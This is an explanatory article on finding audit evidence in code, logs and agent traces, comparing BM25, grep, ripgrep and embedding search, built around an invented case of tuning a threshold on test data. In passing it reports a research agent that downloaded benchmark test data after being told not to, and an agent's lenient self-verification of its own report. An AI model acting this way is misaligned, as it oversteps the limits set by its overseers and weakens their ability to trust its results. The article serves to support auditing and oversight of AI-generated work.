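# Searching code and logs for audit evidence: lexical search, embeddings, grep and long-context reading

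## What an audit of code and logs has to find, and how a search is scored

Auditing software, or research that relies on software, means checking whether a claim about a program or an experiment holds for the code that ran. The auditor may be a person or a large language model, and the claim may concern a security property, a benchmark score or a sentence in a methods section. Usually a few lines decide the matter, such as the line that loads a data file, a value in a configuration file or an entry in a log. The auditor has to search for these lines because there is too much text to read carefully. If the search misses any of them, the auditor reaches a verdict without that evidence and gets no warning that it is missing.

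An audit can draw on four kinds of material: the paper or report that makes the claims; the repository, which holds all the project's files and their history; the logs, which are the time-ordered text that programs write as they run; and, when an AI agent did the work, the trace, which records the agent's messages, its tool calls and the outputs it got back. (A tool call is a model's request for a program to do something, such as run a script or search a folder.) Auditors don't always receive all of this. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a paper and a snapshot of its repository, but no commit history, internet access or means of running the code. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) provided logs as well as code, which raised its auditor's accuracy from 51% on the paper alone to 74%.

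Even a modest audit involves a lot of text. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, paired 276 papers with their code and measured them in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The median paper had 14,200 tokens and the median codebase 39,272, and 73 of the pairs exceeded 100,000. General-purpose software is bigger. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings vs. Grep*, indexed 10,200 source files from ten open-source Python projects, with 35 files in the smallest project and 2,752 in the largest. Agent traces add more text. One agent run in *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, has more than 2,100 numbered steps and also leaves folders of code and logs. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, describe a research agent of that name and audit agents that check its records. They argue that without such help,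 a scientist would face millions of lines of logs and code before every decision.

People are reading a shrinking share of the code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They also found that code output was rising in leading open-source AI projects while review comments per line were falling.

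If the material fits into a model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, the auditor can load all of it and skip the search. Otherwise, a program can rank files by the words they share with a query. It can also rank them using embeddings, which are vectors that a trained model computes from pieces of text so that passages with related meanings tend to lie close together. Or a model can run the searches itself through tool calls, reading each result before deciding what to look for next.

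### An invented case: "holdout_b"

In an invented example, a team trains a classifier that scores each item, and must choose the threshold above which a score counts as a yes. They report that they tuned this threshold on validation data, which researchers set aside for choosing settings. That would be proper practice. Test data are only for the final measurement, and fitting the threshold to them makes the classifier look more accurate than it is.

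The repository contains a script, `tune_threshold.py`, with the line `load_split("holdout_b")`. The repository doesn't record which file `holdout_b` refers to, because the team set that in the launch command and didn't save the command. But one entry in the 40,000-line run log reads `holdout_b -> data/test.csv`. The threshold therefore came from the test data, which makes the claim false.

Queen and colleagues told their agent not to access the test data of ProteinGym, a benchmark on the effects of protein mutations, but the agent downloaded the data anyway. An audit agent traced some cached predictions back to the download and identified the round of research in which it happened. The team then restored the state from the end of the fifth round and resumed with tighter controls.

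### Reaching, recognizing, judging

To catch the false claim about the threshold, the search first has to find the log entry. The auditor then has to recognize that a line about `holdout_b` is relevant to a sentence about validation data. Finally, the auditor has to judge that the sentence is false, rather than that the team kept a second validation file with a misleading name.

Any of these steps can fail while the others work. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions from web pages, traces five failed runs by hand. In three of them, no relevant page appeared in the search results. In another, the results included three of the four relevant pages, but the agent never opened the evidence. In the fifth, the agent opened a section with the right answer, "Red", but replied "white". The five runs are illustrations, so their proportions mean little. *EpiBench* (2026),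 which tests research agents on scientific papers, adds cases where the agent finds the right table but misreads a label or row, and others where it collects evidence early but fails to reuse it in a later turn, which can easily happen in a long audit.

*ContextBench* (2026) measures the gap between the code that agents see and the code they use. Expert developers marked the code needed to resolve each of 1,136 software issues, and the benchmark tracked what the agents opened. Some of what they opened went unused in the final patch, with the loss ranging from 18% for GPT-5 to 44% for Devstral 2, both models from 2025. Inconsistent names also cause failures. Baumgärtner and Gurevych saw GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model, fail to match variables that had one name in the paper and another in the code, which is a small-scale version of the `holdout_b` problem.

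An auditor can reach the wrong judgment even with all the evidence in hand. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) ran an automatic check that compares the numbers in a report with the results file and the run log. The check flagged all 49 reports in which these disagreed, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared in all three places. A language model that read the same material flagged 23 of those 25. If the invented team had copied the test data into a file called `validation.csv`, the report, script and log would agree, and a check for agreement would pass them.

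*Know It, Act on It* (2026), a study of how assistants use what they remember about a person, uses a test that can also show at which step an auditor fails. The experimenters first give the model the right passage. If it now succeeds, the search was at fault. If it still fails, they give it the bare fact. If it then succeeds, it could not extract the fact from the passage, and if it fails again, it could not act on the fact. For `holdout_b`, we would first supply the log entry and then, if the model still failed, tell it that `holdout_b` is the test file.

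### One line, several lines, or no line at all

How much a search has to find depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know which file `holdout_b` stands for needs only one line and can stop looking after finding it.

To check whether a team tuned its threshold on validation data, an auditor needs the sentence in the report, the call in the script and the entry in the log. None of these looks suspicious alone, since every project loads its test file at some point. If a search finds each piece 90% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all three only 73% of the time. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, argue that evidence of research agents' most damaging failures is often scattered in this way. In their example, a manuscript claims a gain of 4.2 percentage points, but the experiment log shows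 a smaller gain or none.

Queen and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they planted errors in the reported claims of three research systems and asked a model to find them in the traces. In one report, they removed the warning that the same validation set was used for both model selection and final evaluation. The evidence was still in the trace, but it was scattered across separate experiments, and all three auditors missed it. In another trace, a dataset summary only pointed to the output that contained the true value, and three of six auditors missed that the report gave 58.7% where the data gave 44.3%.

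The pieces of evidence can also be far apart in a run. At step 603 of the 2,100-step run from *Into the Unknown*, the agent writes a script to audit its report. At step 2,076, a check of 52 records prints that it found no problems. The paper tags both actions as lenient self-verification, but an auditor who found only the later message would be reassured by it.

Some audit questions are about absence, such as whether anything read the test file before the final evaluation. A single line can show that something did, but the auditor can only infer that nothing did by looking everywhere such a line could appear. An empty search result isn't enough, because the query may have used the wrong name. For example, searching the invented repository for "test" would miss the tuning script. Luo and colleagues therefore hold that leakage of test data into model building calls for verification over the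 full trace, covering when and how the system accessed each dataset.

Some absences are easy to notice, though. The models that Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested were best at finding steps that a paper describes but its code lacks, presumably because the paper provides a list of what to look for. They were worst at finding code components that the paper never mentions. A concealed use of test data is closer to the second case.

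### Scoring a ranking

Benchmarks score a search against a set of right answers, which for code is usually a set of gold files. Suppose a search over the invented project returns ten ranked files, and the two files that matter are `tune_threshold.py` and the run log. In ranking A the script is second and the log is eighth, while in ranking B the script is first and the log is not among the ten.

Recall is the share of the relevant files that the search returned. Precision is the share of the returned files that are relevant. Both usually come with a cutoff, so that recall at 5 considers only the first five results. The hit rate at k is cruder: a query scores 1 if at least one relevant file is among the first k results and 0 if none is, and the rate is the average over all queries. A further measure, nDCG@10 (normalized discounted cumulative gain), rewards placing relevant files near the top:

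$$\text{nDCG@10}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if the file at rank $i$ is relevant and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ is what the sum would be if all relevant files were ranked first. For two relevant files, $Z = 1 + 0.631 = 1.631$. In ranking A, the script at rank 2 adds 0.631 and the log at rank 8 adds 0.315, so the score is 0.946 / 1.631, or 0.58. In ranking B, the script adds 1 and the log adds nothing, so the score is 1 / 1.631, or 0.61.

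| Measure | Ranking A (script 2nd, log 8th) | Ranking B (script 1st, log missing) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit at 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hit at 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision at 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Recall at 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recall at 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| nDCG@10 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Ranking B has the higher nDCG@10, although it lacks the only file that proves the claim false. Mean reciprocal rank, which *Scientific Code Search at Scale* (2026) uses alongside recall and nDCG, also favors B. It averages one divided by the rank of the first relevant result, so A scores 0.5 and B scores 1.

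Scores also depend heavily on which files count as gold. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real GitHub issues in which a system must change a repository so that its tests pass. It includes the patch that resolved each issue, and researchers commonly treat the files edited in that patch as the right answers. A patch for the invented case would edit the script but not the log. With the script as the only gold file, B scores a perfect 1.0 and A scores 0.63. On one set of real queries, Xue and colleagues' embedding model led a well-tuned word-matching method by 0.034 in nDCG@10. The lead grew to 0.165 when the gold files also included the software tests that each change had edited.

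Scoring by file hides a further loss when the audit depends on finding specific lines. In *ContextBench*, GPT-5 with a simple agent that works through shell commands reached a recall of 0.68 and a precision of 0.71 on files, but 0.61 and 0.30 on lines. Recall is undefined when no relevant file exists, because it divides zero by zero. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) has 82 such queries among its 427 and evaluates them separately from the main leaderboard.

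### Why an audit leans on recall

A question-answering system can do well with a high hit rate, because it needs only one passage that contains the answer and gains little from others that repeat it. But an auditor who works from ranking B opens the tuning script, sees a plausible name for a validation file and passes the claim. Nothing in the results indicates that a log is missing from them. Baumgärtner and Gurevych argue more generally that a missed discrepancy silently gives false assurance, whereas a human reviewer can filter out a false alarm.

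Agents are also much more likely to find one problem than to find all of them. Li and colleagues compared each agent's top ten findings with problems that users had reported on GitHub. On papers from the ICLR 2026 conference, their best agent (OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5) produced findings related to at least one reported problem for 89.7% of papers, and to every reported problem for 65.6%. When a finding had to name substantially the same problem with the same trigger, the figures were 59.7% and 34.8%. The agents often found the right region of the code without identifying the fault.

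Recall is easy to raise if false positives aren't counted, since an auditor who flags everything misses nothing. A false positive during the search mostly adds reading time, so it makes sense to return too many files at that stage, but a false positive in the verdict is a false accusation. Dong had a model read short Python programs eight times each and counted a program as flagged if any reading raised a blocking objection. This caught 30.0% of the defective programs and also flagged 16.0% of the correct ones. Pooling twenty readings from three model families raised recall to 48.2%, with 36.0% of the correct programs flagged.

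## Lexical search: ranking files and log entries by shared words

Lexical search compares the words or characters of a query with those in the text. On code and logs, this usually means using BM25 or grep. BM25 is a formula that scores every file against a query so that the best matches can be listed first, while grep is a command that prints every line matching a pattern, without ranking them. Both ignore meaning, so they treat `validation` and `holdout` as different strings.

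### How BM25 scores a file

BM25 (BM stands for "best matching") came out of the Okapi search system at City University, London, and many search engines still use it. Before any search, a program splits each file into tokens, which here are usually lower-cased words. It then builds an inverted index, which works like the index at the back of a book. For each token, the index lists the files that contain it and how many times it appears in each. To answer a query, the program looks up only the query's tokens, so a file that shares none of them gets no score.

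The score of a file $d$ for a query $q$ is a sum over the query's tokens:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f_{t,d}\,(k_1+1)}{f_{t,d}+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

Here $f_{t,d}$ is the number of times token $t$ occurs in the file, $|d|$ is the file's length in tokens and $L$ is the average length. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare tokens more weight. If $n_t$ of the $N$ files contain the token, then

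$$\text{IDF}(t)=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)$$

Lucene, a widely used open-source search library, uses this version. The classical version lacks the "1 +", so it gives a negative weight to any token that more than half the files contain (Radha and Goktas, 2026, *Improving BM25 Code Retrieval Under Fixed Generic Tokenization*). Two programs described as running BM25 can therefore score the same files differently.

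The constant $k_1$ controls saturation, which is how quickly repeats of a word stop adding to the score. With $k_1 = 1.5$ and a file of average length, one occurrence multiplies the IDF by 1, two by 1.43 and ten by 2.17. The multiplier approaches 2.5 but never reaches it. The constant $b$ controls how much the formula lowers the score of matches in long files, from 0 (no correction for length) to 1 (full correction). Most systems use a value in between, because a file may be long because it is wordy or because it covers more topics.

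### Two files and one query

Suppose the example repository has 200 files averaging 300 tokens each, and the auditor searches for "threshold validation". Nine files contain "threshold" and 40 contain "validation", so the terms' IDFs are 3.052 and 1.602. The table compares the tuning script with a user guide, using $k_1 = 1.5$ and $b = 0.75$.

| | `tune_threshold.py` | `docs/guide.md` |
|---|---|---|
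| Length in tokens | 150 | 600 |
| Occurrences of "threshold" | 6 | 1 |
| Occurrences of "validation" | 0 | 8 |
| Score from "threshold" | 3.052 × 15 / 6.9375 = 6.60 | 3.052 × 2.5 / 3.625 = 2.10 |
| Score from "validation" | 0 | 1.602 × 20 / 10.625 = 3.02 |
| Total | 6.60 | 5.12 |

The script ranks first even though it doesn't contain the word "validation", because "threshold" is rarer and the script is short. With $b = 0$, the guide would rank first, scoring 6.42 to the script's 6.10, so the order depends on a setting that few auditors look at.

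Length normalization penalizes logs more heavily. If a program indexes a log as one file, and the log is 100 times the average length, a single occurrence of a word in it counts for about 2% of what it would in a file of average length. Splitting the log into chunks, perhaps one per entry, makes more sense. But the decisive entry, `holdout_b -> data/test.csv`, contains neither "threshold" nor "validation", so it scores zero as its own chunk.

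### Splitting names into words

English text mostly splits at spaces and punctuation, but code runs words together, as in `loadTestSet` or `load_test_set`. Whether a search for "test" finds such a name depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text. Radha and Goktas compared four tokenizers on 50,000 documents from a benchmark that pairs code in the Go language with short descriptions. The middle column below shows an invented line split in each of the four ways.

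| Tokenizer | Tokens from `loadTestSet("holdout_b")` | BM25's nDCG@10 on Go |
|---|---|---|
| Splits at spaces only | the whole expression, as one token | 0.149 |
| General-purpose default | `loadtestset`, `holdout_b` | 0.309 |
| Parts of names only | `load`, `test`, `set`, `holdout`, `b` | 0.469 |
| Whole names and their parts | all of the tokens in the two rows above | 0.563 |

Keeping both whole names and their parts also helped on Java (by 28% over the default) and Ruby (by 22%). On Python it made almost no difference, and splitting only at spaces did best, 17.5% above the default. Radha and Goktas attribute this to Python's names, which often consist of ordinary words joined by underscores, so the whole name is more informative than its parts. Xue and colleagues found that splitting names did help BM25 on Python when they indexed files in chunks of 1,000 characters, though indexing whole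 files helped more. An auditor who inherits a search tool should check how its tokenizer handles a few names from the repository.

A name that occurs in only one file should lead straight to that file, but the logarithm in IDF limits the name's weight. In Radha and Goktas's index of 182,440 documents, `handleWebSocketUpgrade` occurs once and has a weight of 11.7, while "middleware" occurs in 1,820 documents and still has a weight of 4.6. For a query with both words and "auth", BM25 ranked the correct document 23rd, behind documents that shared only the more common words. Replacing the logarithm with a faster-growing function moved the correct document to first place and raised nDCG@10 on the full Go collection from 0.258 to 0.487. But when the index contained both whole names and their parts, the same change added almost nothing (0.564 against 0.563, on 50,000 documents), so the main problem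 was that names had been split.

### Log lines, numbers and boilerplate

Logs are much more repetitive than code. Suppose the auditor indexes each of the invented log's 40,000 lines separately, and 38,000 of them report a training loss. The word "loss" then has an IDF of 0.05, and a query for it returns a huge group of lines with nearly equal scores, whose order means little. A number that appears on only one line has an IDF of 10.2, about 200 times as high.

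Lexical search also gives heavy weight to timestamps, run identifiers and code version hashes. Searching for a run's identifier is therefore a very good way to find the lines about that run, but a timestamp that the auditor accidentally pastes into a query can outweigh every meaningful word in it. Numbers also have to match exactly. An accuracy reported as 44.3% may appear in the log as 0.443 or 0.44297, and lexical search treats these as unrelated. Some tokenizers discard numbers altogether, including one used in *Practical Code RAG at Scale* (2025), which also removed punctuation and left names whole. For retrieving context to complete code, it did as well as splitting text into the fragments that language models use, and its index took a ninth of the time to build. In an audit, the same tokenizer would make every random seed, score and threshold unsearchable.

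Stack traces, the lists of function calls that a program prints when it crashes, cause problems both in the logs being searched and in queries. In a log, a trace runs over many lines, so indexing line by line separates the error message from the name of the file that raised it. In a query, a trace adds dozens of rare function names, many from outside libraries. It also points to where the program failed, which may be far from the mistake that caused the failure.

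Boilerplate in a query can harm search results even more. Xue and colleagues used the text of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) as queries. Pull requests for Django, a large Python web framework, contain long standard forms with checklists and ticket headings. With the forms left in, BM25 returned the same few files for almost every query, and its nDCG@10 fell to 0.010. Removing the form cut one query from 1,730 characters to 193. An auditor who pastes a reporting checklist into the search box can expect similar results.

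### How one paper set up its BM25

Researchers who compare search methods have to settle all these details for their BM25 baseline, and they often explain little about their choices. In *CodeGrep*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to search repositories and compared it with BM25. They are unusually open about the baseline and devote an appendix to its configuration.

They indexed only Python files and skipped virtual environments and build output. Their tokenizer, which they describe as deliberately simple, splits text at whitespace, keeps only letters, digits, underscores, full stops and slashes, converts letters to lower case, and drops single characters and web addresses. They used the default values from a common software library, $k_1 = 1.5$ and $b = 0.75$, and did not tune them on the evaluation data. They returned the top two files for each query because their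 own model returned an average of 1.31 files.

They also tested two of their choices. Since bug reports often mention folders and file names, they built a second index over file paths and added its scores with double weight. The average result did not change. Their explanation is that the tokenizer keeps slashes and full stops, so path fragments already appear as long tokens in the main index. That may be right, but the same tokenizer would turn `django/contrib/admin/options.py` into one token, which a query for "admin" cannot match. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether paths help when a tokenizer splits them. Leaving out the test directories changed the score by less than 0.01, although about 36% of the evaluation instances had a test file among the gold files.

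It isn't entirely clear what those gold files were. The main text describes them as files that earlier agents had opened and used, which engineers then checked, but the appendix describes them as the files that the SWE-bench patch edited. The 36% fits the first description better, because SWE-bench's patches contain no test files.

With these settings, BM25 reached a precision of 0.375 and a recall of 0.386. Returning five files instead of two raised recall and lowered precision. Chen and colleagues preferred two because they were giving the results to a coding agent. Irrelevant files would distract it, and it could often find a missing file by itself. An auditor would choose the longer list, because missing a file is a worse error in an audit than including an irrelevant one.

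This baseline would find neither the script nor the log entry in the `holdout_b` case. Read literally, its rules turn `load_split("holdout_b")` into a single token because it contains no spaces, so a query for `holdout_b` would not match the script. The name stands alone in the log entry, but the index leaves out logs. The baseline is still reasonable for finding Python files to edit, which is what Chen and colleagues needed.

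### grep: every match, in no order of importance

Grep reads the files and prints each line that matches a given pattern. The pattern can be a fixed string or a regular expression, a notation for describing many strings at once. For example, `holdout_[a-z]` matches `holdout_a`, `holdout_b` and so on. Grep uses no index, weighting or cutoff, and its matches don't depend on how a tokenizer split the text, so a search for `Test` finds `loadTestSet`.

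Grep prints every matching line in the files it searches, so if it prints nothing, the string is not in those files. An auditor who reads only BM25's first ten results has no such guarantee, because the eleventh may also contain the query's words. However, grep can produce too much output to read easily. A search for "test" in a large project can print thousands of lines, with the important one anywhere among them.

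The guarantee also has conditions, which are listed in the manual from GNU (2023), whose version of grep is standard on Linux. By default, grep distinguishes upper from lower case. If it takes a file for binary data, it reports that the file matches but doesn't show the matching lines. A recursive search, which covers a folder and everything inside it, skips any symbolic links (files that point to other files) it finds there. A pattern cannot match across a line break, so `load_split(.*holdout_b` finds the call on one line but misses it if the argument is on the next line. The option `-w`, for whole words, counts the underscore as part of a word, so `grep -w test` matches `data/test.csv` but not `test_set`.

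ripgrep, a popular alternative to grep, skips more files. According to its *User Guide* and Debian's manual page, *RG(1)*, it leaves out hidden files, binary files and everything listed in `.gitignore`, the file that tells version control what not to track, by default. The guide's example of an ignored folder is `log/`. These defaults suit programmers, who rarely want old output in their results, but an auditor could search the invented repository for `holdout_b`, see only the script and conclude that no log mentions it. Adding `-uuu` to the command turns off all three filters.

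When a language model runs the search, the software around it may also limit the results. The search tool that Chen and colleagues gave their model searched only Python files and returned at most 50 matches and 4,096 characters. Such limits keep the model's context from filling up, but an auditor can't tell whether the list is complete.

Even a complete list of matches includes only text that fits the pattern. A script that builds the path as `"data/" + split + ".csv"` can read the test file even though the string `test.csv` appears nowhere in the code.

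### When the query and the evidence use different words

According to the report in the invented case, the team tuned the threshold on "validation data". A search for "validation" finds neither the line in the script nor the entry in the log. A search for "threshold" finds the script, and a search for "test" finds the log entry along with every other line that mentions a test. Only `holdout_b` finds both, and nothing in the report would suggest that name to the auditor. Researchers call this problem vocabulary mismatch, and it affects BM25 and grep equally. Tuning $k_1$ or $b$ doesn't help, because a missing word adds zero to the BM25 score under any settings.

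Small differences in a query's wording can greatly change the ranking. Xue and colleagues describe a change to pandas, a Python data library, involving a function whose documentation said it accepted something it did not. When the query stated this in full sentences, BM25 ranked the right file first. With the original title, which included "DOC" and "docs", the file fell to eighth place and a documentation settings file came top. On Django, the query "simplify_regexp doesn't replace trailing groups", which names the function, got a perfect score, while "Skipped DB cache deletion when culling offset is zero", which names no function, scored 0.

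A distinctive word in a query can also be the wrong one to search for. In a case from Chen and colleagues, a coding agent had to fix a Django bug whose report included an example from outside software called `oauth2`. The agent searched for `oauth2` six times, although the word doesn't appear in Django's code, and had no fix after 74 actions. When given a list of three candidate files that included the right one, the same agent fixed the bug in 15 actions.

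One remedy is to add likely words to the query. Xue and colleagues had a language model guess, from each query alone, the names of functions, files and error messages that the relevant code might contain. Adding these names to the query raised BM25's nDCG@10 by between 0.11 and 0.19 on four sets of Python queries. The improvement came from the names, since adding prose without them changed almost nothing. An older technique, which adds words from the top results of a first search, made BM25's results worse.

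Another remedy is to change the text being searched. In *Retrieval-Oriented Code Representations in Agentic Bug Localization*, Caumartin, Chen and Costa (2026) had a model write a short summary of each file's role, in language closer to that of a bug report. Searching these summaries instead of file paths improved the hit rate at 5 by up to 40%, and the summaries took up less than a tenth of the space of the source code. In an audit, a summary may leave out the one line that matters, because the model writes the summary before anyone has asked about that line.

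Having a model guess which names to search for works best when the names are predictable. Xue and colleagues tested well-known open-source projects and acknowledge that their model may already have known the code. A model could not guess that a team called its test data `holdout_b`, so the auditor has to find the script that contains the name first, then search for that name.

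## Embedding search, and how it compares with lexical search on the same repositories

Embedding search, also called dense retrieval, can match a query to a passage that shares no words with it. A neural network called an encoder turns the query and each piece of the repository into a vector, a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. The search returns the pieces whose vectors are closest to the query's. Programmers use "holdout" and "validation" in similar contexts, so an encoder trained on a lot of code will probably give them similar vectors. An auditor who searches for validation data therefore has some chance of finding `load_split("holdout_b")` without knowing the name.

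### From files to vectors

Encoders can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a program first cuts each file into chunks. Xue and colleagues used chunks of 1,000 characters with an overlap of ten lines. The encoder turns each chunk into one vector, and the program stores the vectors in an index. When a query arrives, the encoder computes a vector for it too, and the program compares this with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A file then takes the score of its best chunk:

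$$\text{score}(q,f)=\max_{c\in f}\cos\big(E(q),E(c)\big)$$

Here $E(q)$ is the query's vector and $E(c)$ is the vector of a chunk $c$ in file $f$. If the three chunks of the tuning script score 0.31, 0.62 and 0.28, the script scores 0.62. One good passage is enough to rank a long file highly, but the score doesn't combine weak evidence from several chunks.

Exact search, which compares the query with every stored vector, is quick for a single repository. Very large collections often need approximate nearest-neighbor search, which checks only part of the index and sometimes misses a close vector. An auditor should use exact search where possible.

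Encoders learn which texts to place close together from pairs of a query and a passage that answers it, such as a comment and the function it describes. Training moves the two vectors in each pair together and pushes other vectors away. A claim in a report and a log entry that refutes it are an unusual pair, so there is less reason to expect an encoder to place them close together.

An embedding search also returns its ten nearest chunks even if none is relevant, because every chunk has some similarity to every query. So unlike grep, it can't show that a string is absent.

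### What the vectors lose

An encoder usually drops any text past its length limit without warning. Xue and colleagues found that on Django, embeddings of whole files scored 0.153 below BM25 in nDCG@10 because the encoders cut off long files. When they split the files into chunks, embeddings scored 0.119 above BM25.

Even text that does fit loses detail. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a survey, uses the term "lexical collapse" for the loss of exact wording when an encoder compresses text of any length into a fixed-size vector. Two scripts that differ only in loading `holdout_a` or `holdout_b` will probably get almost the same vector, while a grep for either name returns only the script that contains it. The same goes for accuracies of 0.443 and 0.434, and for the sentences "the script reads the test file" and "the script never reads the test file", which share a topic.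 *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which encoders failed on fine-grained queries and on queries with logical operations. An auditor can check how severe the problem is in a given repository by searching for a few lines whose location is already known.

Irrelevant text makes embedding search less accurate. When S and colleagues added a million web passages to a small collection of scientific abstracts, the share of relevant abstracts in the first ten results fell by roughly 20%. They call this drowning, and their simplified mathematical model predicts that it gets worse as documents get longer, because one vector then has to represent more things. A decisive entry could be lost this way in a log with 38,000 nearly identical loss lines. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) adds that off-the-shelf encoders have blind spots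 for particular entities (named people or things).

Finally, an index reflects the repository as it was when the index was built. Xue and colleagues searched for the files behind pull requests from 2026 in code that was about three years older. Searching the code from just before each change instead shifted embeddings' lead over BM25 by at most 0.025. But they had already dropped queries whose relevant files didn't exist in the older code, including 55 pull requests from 2026, so the comparison left out the cases where a stale index does the most harm. For an audit, the index has to be built from the version of the code that ran.

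### A proved limit, and how much it explains

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that vectors of a given size cannot serve every possible request. Suppose there are $n$ documents, and that for every set of $k$ documents there should be a query that ranks exactly those $k$ first. All vectors have length 1 and contain $d$ numbers. To allow for noise, every wanted document must score at least $2\gamma$ above every unwanted one. Then

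$$d\;\ge\;\frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of different sets of $k$ documents.

The proof bounds how many query vectors can fit in the unit ball. For any two different sets, some document $i$ is only in the first and some document $j$ is only in the second. The first query must score $i$ at least $2\gamma$ above $j$, and the second must do the reverse, so switching queries changes the difference between the two scores by at least $4\gamma$. The vectors of $i$ and $j$ are at most 2 apart, so the two query vectors must be at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $1+\gamma$. Volume in $d$ dimensions grows with the $d$-th power of the radius, so at most $(1+1/\gamma)^d$ balls fit. There is one ball for each of the $\binom{n}{k}$ sets, so $\binom{n}{k}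 \le (1+1/\gamma)^d$, and taking logarithms gives the result.

The limit is mild for a single repository. With $\gamma = 0.1$, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical, an embedding needs at least 5 dimensions to be able to retrieve every one of the 19,900 possible pairs from 200 files, and common encoders have 768 or more. For sets of 1,000 from a million documents, it needs at least 3,296, close to the 4,096 of the largest encoders. These are minimums, and more dimensions may be needed. When Weller and colleagues let an optimizer place the vectors freely, without having to represent language, pairs from 100 documents needed more than 18 dimensions, although the formula gives 4. Still, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that a dimension proportional to $k\log(n/k)$ is enough to retrieve any set of $k$ documents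 from $n$ with the largest possible margin, so the required dimension grows only slowly with the size of the collection.

Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short profiles listing things a person likes, to test real encoders. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing, and two profiles are relevant. The relevant profiles all come from a group of 46, and the queries cover nearly every pair in it. Leading encoders struggled to return even 20% of the relevant profiles in their first 100 results, while BM25 returned nearly all of them. In a version with only the 46 profiles, replacing the liked things with synonyms cut BM25's score by more than 89% and that of one encoder, Qwen3 Embedding, by 39%.

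The dimension limit probably doesn't cause these failures. S and colleagues point out that $2k+1$ dimensions are always enough if no margin is required, so 5 are enough for LIMIT. Weller and colleagues fitted the 46 profiles into 12 dimensions. S and colleagues blame the unusual documents, since encoders rarely see long lists of unrelated likes in training. Training on LIMIT raised the share of relevant profiles that appeared in their encoder's first ten results from about 1% to 40%. A similar experiment by Weller and colleagues reached only 2.8%, but they trained on likes that never appear in the test queries, while S and colleagues split the LIMIT data at random.

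Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, attribute poor retrieval mainly to the query vectors. They kept the document vectors fixed and calculated, for each query, a vector that would rank the relevant documents first. These ideal vectors reached a recall above 95% on nearly all of 20 datasets, while the vectors that encoders produced rarely passed 50%. The comparison somewhat overstates the quality of the document vectors, because if only one document is relevant and all vectors have length 1, that document's own vector is a perfect query, whatever the encoder has learned. Even so, the result rules out a lack of dimensions as the main cause of poor retrieval on these datasets.

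Embedding searches often keep returning only one of several relevant documents. Given Wikum and colleagues' results, a badly placed query vector is at least as likely a cause as the geometric limit. *New DeepMind study reveals a hidden bottleneck in vector search*, a VentureBeat article, applies the limit to code, with pull requests as documents and code changes as queries, and treats this symptom as a clear sign of the limit. In the `holdout_b` case, either cause would give the auditor the script without the log entry.

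An alternative is a multi-vector encoder, which stores one vector per token instead of one per chunk. The search matches each query token to the most similar token in the document and adds up the similarity scores. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some tasks single vectors must be exponentially larger than such sets of vectors. Multi-vector encoders also do much better than single-vector ones on LIMIT. This advantage may not hold for code. ColBERTv2, a general-purpose multi-vector encoder, scored 0.397 in nDCG@10 on Xue and colleagues' GitHub issues, below both BM25 (0.498) and their main single-vector encoder (0.532).

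### Thirteen encoders against a well-tuned BM25

Those scores come from RepoPremium, a benchmark that Xue and colleagues built to find out why embeddings beat BM25 in published comparisons while coding agents do well with grep. Each query describes a change to a Python project, and the search ranks the project's files. The relevant files are the one to three existing source files that the change edited, excluding tests. The 1,265 core queries consist of 472 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, and 793 pull requests in their authors' own words. Xue and colleagues tested thirteen encoders. The table shows the main encoder's lead over BM25 in nDCG@10. That encoder is a code model with half a billion parameters. A minus sign means BM25 was ahead.

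| Queries | Number | BM25 on 1,000-character chunks | BM25 on whole files | BM25 on whole files, with model-written names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench issues | 472 | +0.121 | +0.034 | −0.081 |
| Pull requests, 2022 | 367 | +0.191 | +0.125 | −0.062 |
| Pull requests, 2023 | 138 | +0.128 | +0.089 | −0.059 |
| Pull requests, 2026 | 288 | +0.152 | +0.059 | −0.054 |

Earlier comparisons often gave BM25 the same small chunks as the encoder. This handicaps BM25 when the query's words are spread across the right file, because only the words in the best chunk count. Indexing the whole file counts them all. On the SWE-bench issues, switching BM25 to whole files alone removed most of the encoder's lead, and the rest was not statistically significant. None of the thirteen encoders kept a significant lead over BM25 on these issues, and seven fell significantly behind.

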